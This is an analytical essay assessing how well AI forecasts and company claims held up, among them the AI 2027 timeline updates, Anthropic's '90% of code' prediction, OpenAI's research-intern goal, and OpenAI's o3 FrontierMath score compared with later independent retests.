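The authors had already begun grading 2026 by then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. The authors thought the section on early 2026, about coding automation, had held up very well, but not the section on mid-2026. In the scenario, China's government has by then merged its AI projects and made computing power a priority, and the authors saw no sign of the merger. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario.

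Part of the improvement from 65% comes from a change in what they graded. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. Dropping old items makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the two figures are not directly comparable.

The biggest miss was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where the survey used as the measure showed no progress. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader replied that their impression came from the sort of people who already follow AI, and an author agreed that the survey was more trustworthy. But the author also suggested that they might have left the category out, which would have raised the pace in their grading, since public awareness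 doesn't make AI progress faster or slower. Both points are sensible, but an outside adjudicator with rules fixed in April 2025 would not have had to consider either one.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

While grading the old forecast, the authors kept publishing new ones. Their predicted dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table shows their median dates for an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

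| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the change in April. METR had improved its tests and measured new models, and both men now thought the length of task that AI could handle was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The first reason is new data, but outsiders can't check Kokotajlo's impression. The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the authors had not stated clearly before, so that row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

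In November the authors changed their forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in AI 2027. In February, this speedup had been the measure furthest behind the scenario, and it is the one that matters most to the story. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The 1.7 figure rests on a rough estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

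If the estimate is right, the authors' own model did badly on this point, and worse than the scenario it was built to improve on. In August, even the model's most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The authors disclosed this in the same post.

### Judge and contestant

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have an interest in good grades, which strengthen their reputation and their warnings. In their November post, they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development. But they graded more strictly than they had to on several points, choosing 65% when 84% was available and keeping the original baseline for uplift. They published their quantitative predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet, so a critic who dislikes the weights can apply others. Few AI companies give outsiders this much information when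 a forecast can be checked.

An outside grader would help most where the authors had to interpret their own words, as with "frequently", or choose between a published curve and a corrected one. For revenue and benchmark scores, the public record leaves little room for favouritism beyond the choice of weights. An outside grader would do no better than the authors on training runs and uplift, because the companies hold the evidence internally.

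## Executives' dated claims: 90% of code and the automated research intern

AI companies' executives can see internal evidence that outside graders lack, but they also gain the most from a favourable grade. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. Both deadlines have passed, and Amodei and OpenAI have each declared success. Whether either prediction came true depends on details that nobody specified in advance.

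### Ninety per cent of the code

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei predicted a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", or between June and September. He added that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build.

Unlike most executives' predictions, Amodei's has a number and a deadline. But "the code" could mean all the code written worldwide or only Anthropic's, and he gave no probability. The twelve-month version uses the word "may", so no outcome could prove it wrong.

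In September Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", Anthropic's model. Only the top of that range would make the prediction true. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that some people thought the prediction had failed, but that "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with" it was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the stronger statement.

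Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to settle the matter that month. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged, meaning lines that staff added to a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count includes any useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away, he thinks the company's figure was closer to 90% than to 50%. So the prediction gets a different grade under each reading:

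| Whose code, and which lines | Evidence | Verdict for autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | No direct measurement | Almost certainly false |
| All of Anthropic, merged lines | About 50% | False |
| All of Anthropic, throwaway scripts included | Nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly true |
| Some Anthropic teams, merged lines | About 90% | True |

Counting throwaway scripts can greatly increase AI's share of the code written. Suppose Anthropic merges 100,000 lines in a week, and AI wrote half of them. If AI also wrote 400,000 lines of scripts that staff ran once, its share of the total is 450,000 out of 500,000, or 90%.

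Greenblatt thinks the fairest reading of the prediction is the share of merged lines at Anthropic. Most people who ask how much code an engineer wrote mean code that someone kept. Limiting the prediction to Anthropic is generous to Amodei, who hadn't done so. But Greenblatt's 50% rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check Amodei's 90%. An Anthropic employee had also given the 90% figure at a conference, and Greenblatt believes that claim was false.

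Greenblatt also tried to score the prediction. If "three to six months" means a median of four and a half months, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six. That gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Greenblatt guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning his own forecast would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. He had expected the prediction to fail but hadn't published any probabilities beforehand, so he had to reconstruct his own forecast afterward.

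### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic has since published a company-wide figure in a paper called *When AI builds itself*. According to VibecodedThis's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share is unlikely to have been 90% in October 2025 and then fallen while the models improved, so this figure supports Greenblatt's verdict, and Amodei's "absolutely true" was wrong for merged code. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, so his forecast may have been slightly early too.

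The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cover the same paper. The figures most likely differ because they are based on different sets of lines of code.

The only related number for software in general is much lower. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. This is a lower limit on AI's share of code because it leaves out rival tools, private projects and AI-written code that people submit under their own names.

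The share of AI-written code is also a poor guide to how much more engineers get done. An engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand and has AI produce another 900 lines of optional charts and dashboards has reached 90% without doing the original work any faster. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that the engineers should be at least four times as productive, because good companies hold merged code to a high standard whoever wrote it. At that time, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude sped them up by 20–40%, even though it probably already wrote most of the code they merged.

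Anthropic later reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the non-profit that ran the trial of AI coding tools, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles under every economic model he tried. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and that only Claude checked the mathematics.

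The overall speedup is less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The week's work then takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of a week, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed, unless the researcher changed how the work is done. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

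This happens at other companies too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using data from a company that tracks engineering work. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that coding sped up more than software output rose. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. Because the data are work records, these results don't depend on what managers or employees believe about their own speed.

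### Research speed at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that addressed research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

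Both versions can be true, and the private one included the caveat that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public sentence sounded much more definite than the evidence justified. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The AI 2027 team's November forecast used an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the central estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending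 on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers, and research often doesn't have clear answers.

This is much better evidence than an executive's remark, because people outside the company looked at the data, but readers still can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

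Anthropic has also begun regularly publishing a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a human, and some of the ratings come from Claude. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such numbers. If they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, claims like Amodei's will become much easier to check.

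Surveys of staff are a weaker source. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Amodei's largest forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei had described such a system as able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

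Greenblatt turned this forecast into a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do nearly all AI research without people, nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic's own probability is unclear, since some of its statements suggest more than 50% ("we expect") and others perhaps 25% ("could").

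He also worked backwards from the deadline to the progress that Anthropic ought to expect on the way:

| Date | How much faster research engineers work | Tasks on which AI succeeds more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering | – |
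| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | – |

Progress is well behind this schedule. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without help on 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, short of the schedule's milestone for March. The comparison is between different companies and different sets of tasks, but the gap is large.

But Greenblatt's expectations were too cautious. He relied on METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which pointed to about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May. He also expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, and if Kwa is right, Anthropic passed that level in spring 2026. The forecast he gave a 6% chance will probably still fail his test, but it now deserves a higher probability.

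Without a test like Greenblatt's, Anthropic could probably declare success. AI has already proved unsolved theorems, and OpenAI released a large batch in October, so a friendly grader could point to the comparison with Nobel winners and skip the parts about working alone for weeks, while a hostile grader could point to the novels. Greenblatt's test mostly avoids this because it measures what work AI can take over, although only the companies can see the result for AI research. His larger worry is that Anthropic will be slow to admit a miss, even though its warnings about dangerous AI depend on people trusting what it says about the state of the technology.

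### The automated research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set OpenAI two goals in October 2025, to have an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal.

The announcement defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2025 wording had no definition that outsiders could apply. Earlier in 2026, the website Greverse described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that would handle specific problems taking a person several days. The length of task stayed about the same, but "autonomous" became "under human direction". Since human interns also work under direction,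 that change is less serious than the fact that OpenAI published the definition together with the verdict.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It also describes the evidence as mostly about spending, which is largely true:

| Evidence | What OpenAI reported | Does it bear on the definition? |
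|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Not directly |
| Spending | Over $600 a day for the median researcher, and over $7,000 for the top tenth | Not directly |
| Experiments | A record number per experimenter in August | Very little |
| Kinds of work | More troubleshooting and monitoring, but hardly any high-level planning | Somewhat |
| Task success | Generally rose from January to July | Yes |
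| Human interventions | At least one in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Yes |

The 3.1 figure attracted the most attention. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and divides by eight, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of running time for each day a person works. Six hours spent on a failed task add as much to the total as six hours spent on a successful one, and running more agents at once raises the figure even if no agent improves. The figure measures how much OpenAI's researchers use the tools, which they presumably find useful, but it doesn't show that an agent can do several days of research.

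The number of experiments has a different weakness, because it could rise even without better agents. OpenAI's computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments, as OpenAI says.

Task success is the right measure, but the evidence is too limited. The longest tasks the September post discusses individually take four to eight hours, at most one workday, while the definition mentions a few days. An AI system graded the tasks, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was unclear. The post also includes no comparison with human interns, the most natural test of an "intern-level" assistant.

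In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, gave more exact success rates. The Rundown AI reports that agents working without help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection rather than better agents. Performance also varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a trained model.

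If a three-day task were three one-day tasks in a row, an agent with a 35% success rate on each would finish all three about 4% of the time (0.35³). That estimate is probably too low, because agents can fix their own mistakes and a supervisor can help them. Still, agents are very unlikely to have finished most multi-day tasks without help in September.

OpenAI probably did meet its own definition, because it is easy to meet. "Can carry out" sets no success rate, and "under human direction" allows people to step in as often as they like. A system that finished one multi-day task in ten, with regular corrections, would qualify. Few people who heard Altman's prediction in 2025 would have had such a system in mind.

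OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining its methods, warning that overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest, and following up within weeks with figures that included failures. It also had motives beyond sales. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same weekend for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

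The follow-up also included a survey of 101 people. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. This may overstate the agents' value, since METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can feel faster while working more slowly. In interviews, the same company's researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor.

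Outsiders can run a better test by using unpublished research, whose findings no model could have learned in training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on two AI papers that hadn't yet been published, done with the researchers who wrote them. It concludes that agents can't yet do open-ended research of this kind. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, so this doesn't refute the company's claim. But more tests with unpublished work would be a good way to judge OpenAI's 2028 goal.

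### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a much more modest account of its own research in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

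*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) covers an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

These statements may not contradict each other. The company released more models after its October report, and AI may have helped more with those. "Major factor" could also mean that AI did much of the work without speeding it up, which is what the October report described. But a reader who saw only the interview would conclude that AI had sped DeepMind up, while the last published measurement showed no speedup. The October report deserves more weight because it gives numbers and because a company selling AI has little reason to understate how much AI helps it. An updated index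 would show whether the trend has changed since October.

DeepMind's figures also weaken the case for inferring faster research from AI-written code. AI wrote most of the code at both DeepMind and Anthropic, but DeepMind measured no significant acceleration, while METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Some of that difference may arise because the companies use different indices and define AI-led work differently.

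Comparable data may soon be available. In November Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its main stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Records of the same measure from two companies over several years give outsiders a baseline that neither company can easily revise later. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would miss much of what matters for these claims.

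### Rules written in advance

Neither prediction needed much more than a paragraph of extra detail. These rules would have settled them:

| | 90% of code | Research intern |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges in September 2025 | In September 2026 an OpenAI system will complete at least 50 of 100 research tasks |
| What counts | All teams' merged lines, leaving out one-off scripts, generated data and copied libraries | Well-defined tasks that took skilled researchers two to four days, drawn at random from OpenAI's past projects |
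| Human help | A line that a person rewrites counts as human | One written brief and at most five later messages per task |
| Adjudicator | An outside auditor who can read the code records | Outside researchers who don't know whether a person or an AI did each task |
| No published result within 60 days | The claim counts as false | The claim counts as false |
| Stated probability | 65%, on Greenblatt's reading | Whatever OpenAI believed |

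Amodei's claim would have failed under this rule. A version covering all software would need a different measure, such as a random sample of professional programmers' work. OpenAI's claim is harder to judge, because nobody has published success rates for multi-day tasks with limited help. Judging by the figures for shorter tasks, it would more likely have failed than passed.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Someone could defend 40 tasks out of 100 or ten messages instead. With only 100 tasks, a system whose true success rate is 50% could easily score from 40 to 60. The thresholds would still be useful because the company would have fixed them before seeing the results. The agents would also have to work from a copy of the code that predates each project, or they could find the finished solution.

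The company needs a publishing deadline because it holds the data. Without a deadline, a company that misses its target could leave the prediction unresolved forever by saying nothing. The law on clinical trials sets a similar deadline for results, though the FDA hardly enforces it. Here the penalty would be automatic, because anyone keeping a scorecard could record a missed deadline without the company's cooperation.

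OpenAI still has more than a year to do this for its other goal, an automated researcher by March 2028. The September post describes this researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but sets no test for it.

### Whether grading discourages predictions

Greenblatt worried that his criticism of Amodei might discourage executives from making specific predictions. Most executives make few that anyone can check. If critics mock those who make more, the safest choice is to make none, and the public loses some of the best-informed forecasts available. Greenblatt promised to go out of his way to praise leaders who make meaningful short-term predictions.

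Executives will keep talking about the future because investors, customers and recruits want to hear about it, so the main danger is probably vagueness rather than silence. Phrases such as "we may be in a world" or "pretty well on track" commit them to nothing. Critics can discourage this by giving vague predictions no credit when events happen to fit them, since executives can now use such predictions to gain a reputation for foresight at no risk.

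Stating probabilities would also help, since critics have little reason to mock an executive for missing a prediction made at 65%. A written grading rule protects the forecaster too. If Amodei had specified in March 2025 that his prediction covered only Anthropic's merged code, critics would have had no grounds to grade him on the whole software industry.

Refusing to admit a missed prediction should draw harsher criticism than the miss itself. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's "absolutely true" than by the original prediction. He responded by discounting Amodei's offhand remarks, but he still trusts the precise statements in the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models. This seems about right, because it penalizes an executive for carelessness but not for making a precise claim that turns out to be wrong.

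Developers can also make admitting mistakes routine. OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, and its public revision history shows that it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An executive could keep a similar page of dated predictions, leaving the original wording in place and entering each outcome beside it.

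## A benchmark score retested: OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A benchmark score can be easier to check than an executive's forecast, because anyone with the model and the questions can rerun the test. Outsiders had neither when OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for o3 in December 2024. The first independent test came four months later and produced a score less than half as high.

### The announcement and the funding

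FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, which a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Epoch kept almost all of the problems private so that models couldn't learn them in training. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

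When OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December, it showed a chart in which o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Willison noted during the broadcast that OpenAI was giving access to the model only to researchers who would help with safety testing.

The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then revealed that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3. The critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

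Epoch AI disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's rivals therefore couldn't practise on the problems without its consent, though OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked.

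OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor to the benchmark doubted that a written promise would be much better, since outsiders couldn't check it and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. A developer can also gain an advantage without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

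### The retest

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published a FrontierMath score of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) compares this score with OpenAI's figure. Epoch's result was less surprising because Glazer had already pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. OpenAI promoted the higher score. Glazer didn't know what it measured and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

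The scores could differ for several reasons without anyone lying. The first is computing time. Models like o3 work through a problem at length before answering, and they usually do better with more time. A company can also run a model many times and submit its most common answer. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times its usual allowance of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), its score rose from 25% to 29%, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Over 32 attempts, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once. Choosing the most common answer would gain less than that, because a correct answer given only once in 32 attempts would not be the most common one.

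The released o3 was also a different model from the December version. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs another benchmark, and said the released model couldn't use as much computing power per question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows a similar drop on its own benchmark. The December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more, while the released one scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. Some of that drop may be because OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of that benchmark's data but had not directly trained the released one on it. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

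According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. That difference can't explain the whole gap between the scores. On 180 problems, 25.2% is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45/290, or about 16%, and it almost certainly solved some of the additions.

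OpenAI confirmed the change of model and the lower computing limit, and Epoch confirmed that its problem set had grown. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI had used more powerful software around the model, but it was guessing, since it wasn't involved in OpenAI's tests. Nobody has published how much each factor contributed to the difference in scores.

The 25.2% was probably an accurate score for a system that customers never got. Such large gaps seem unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, with its own measurements, and most matched closely. But anyone who saw the December chart and started using o3 in April had good reason to feel misled.

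### The holdout set

A holdout set can show whether a developer's access to the rest of a test has inflated its model's score. The tester gives the model every problem under the same conditions and compares its scores on the held-out problems and the others. If the developer trained on the problems it could see, the model should do clearly better on those.

Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that a FrontierMath holdout set already existed, but Epoch was still building it in January 2025. Epoch does not appear to have published a separate holdout score for o3, and it reported only a total from its April test. Checking the December score would require access to a model that OpenAI never released.

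Epoch has published the comparison for later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch tested before its release. (Tiers 1–3 are the original problems and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch added in July 2025.)

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
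| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, according to Epoch, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. But 53 problems make a weak test. If OpenAI's access had made no difference, a gap of ten points or more would still appear about one time in six. The holdout would reveal heavy training on the solutions, but it could easily miss a boost of a few points.

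The holdout is also less secure in Tiers 1–3 than in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the questions and lacks only the solutions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions, but testing a model through its developer's service still sends the questions to the developer's servers. Epoch avoided this with one DeepSeek model, whose weights are public, by running it on another company's computers.

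Epoch also changed its rules, promising to tell the public about industry funding and access, and to tell contributors before they start work. It now publishes scores with a note of how many problems OpenAI can see. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, any company can pay to use the answer-checking programs for a later collection of unsolved problems, on the same terms. These changes are improvements, though OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

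### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Meta also published a score for a model that customers couldn't use. In April 2025 it launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison reproduced.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta’s Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the special version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

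Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta had broken no explicit rule. The word "experimental" was also a disclosure of sorts, but few readers would have taken it to mean that they couldn't download the highly rated model. LMArena changed its policies afterwards. Outsiders settled this dispute within days because the released model was free to download and LMArena had the voting records. In December 2024, o3 was not available to download and LMArena had no voting records for it.

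### FrontierMath in 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that about 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, in which Epoch fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, 42% in total. An error usually lowers a model's score, because a correct answer won't match a wrong answer key. Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected problems, so neither is a precise measure of its ability.

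Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Epoch |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Epoch |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Epoch, before release |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected version) | OpenAI, by its own account |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the September one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The launch figure is in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 量子位. The article also reports that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that at least one model has solved each problem at least once, after Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution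 was close to the intended one.

OpenAI states in its small print that it ran its GPT tests in its research environment or through its public interface. But a score of 97.6% is 40 correct answers out of 41, the complete private set, and OpenAI couldn't see 20 of the Tier 4 problems by Epoch's last published count. Either OpenAI has gained access to more of them or Epoch ran part of the test. OpenAI didn't explain this where it published the score.

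According to the small print, each score is also the maximum at any effort setting, which favours a model with several settings. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each of the 41 problems at each of four settings, a single run would get at least 40 right about 39% of the time, but the best of four runs would do so about 86% of the time. Taking the maximum hardly matters for judging whether Astra has mastered Tier 4, but it can matter a lot when two models are a few points apart.

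OpenAI changed its rivals' scores too. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. They listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on Tier 4 when the announcement first appeared on 3 September, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI's table later showed 87.8% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it was correcting the numbers to give its best estimate. That is plausible, since one problem is worth 2.4 points, but readers saw no note explaining the changes.

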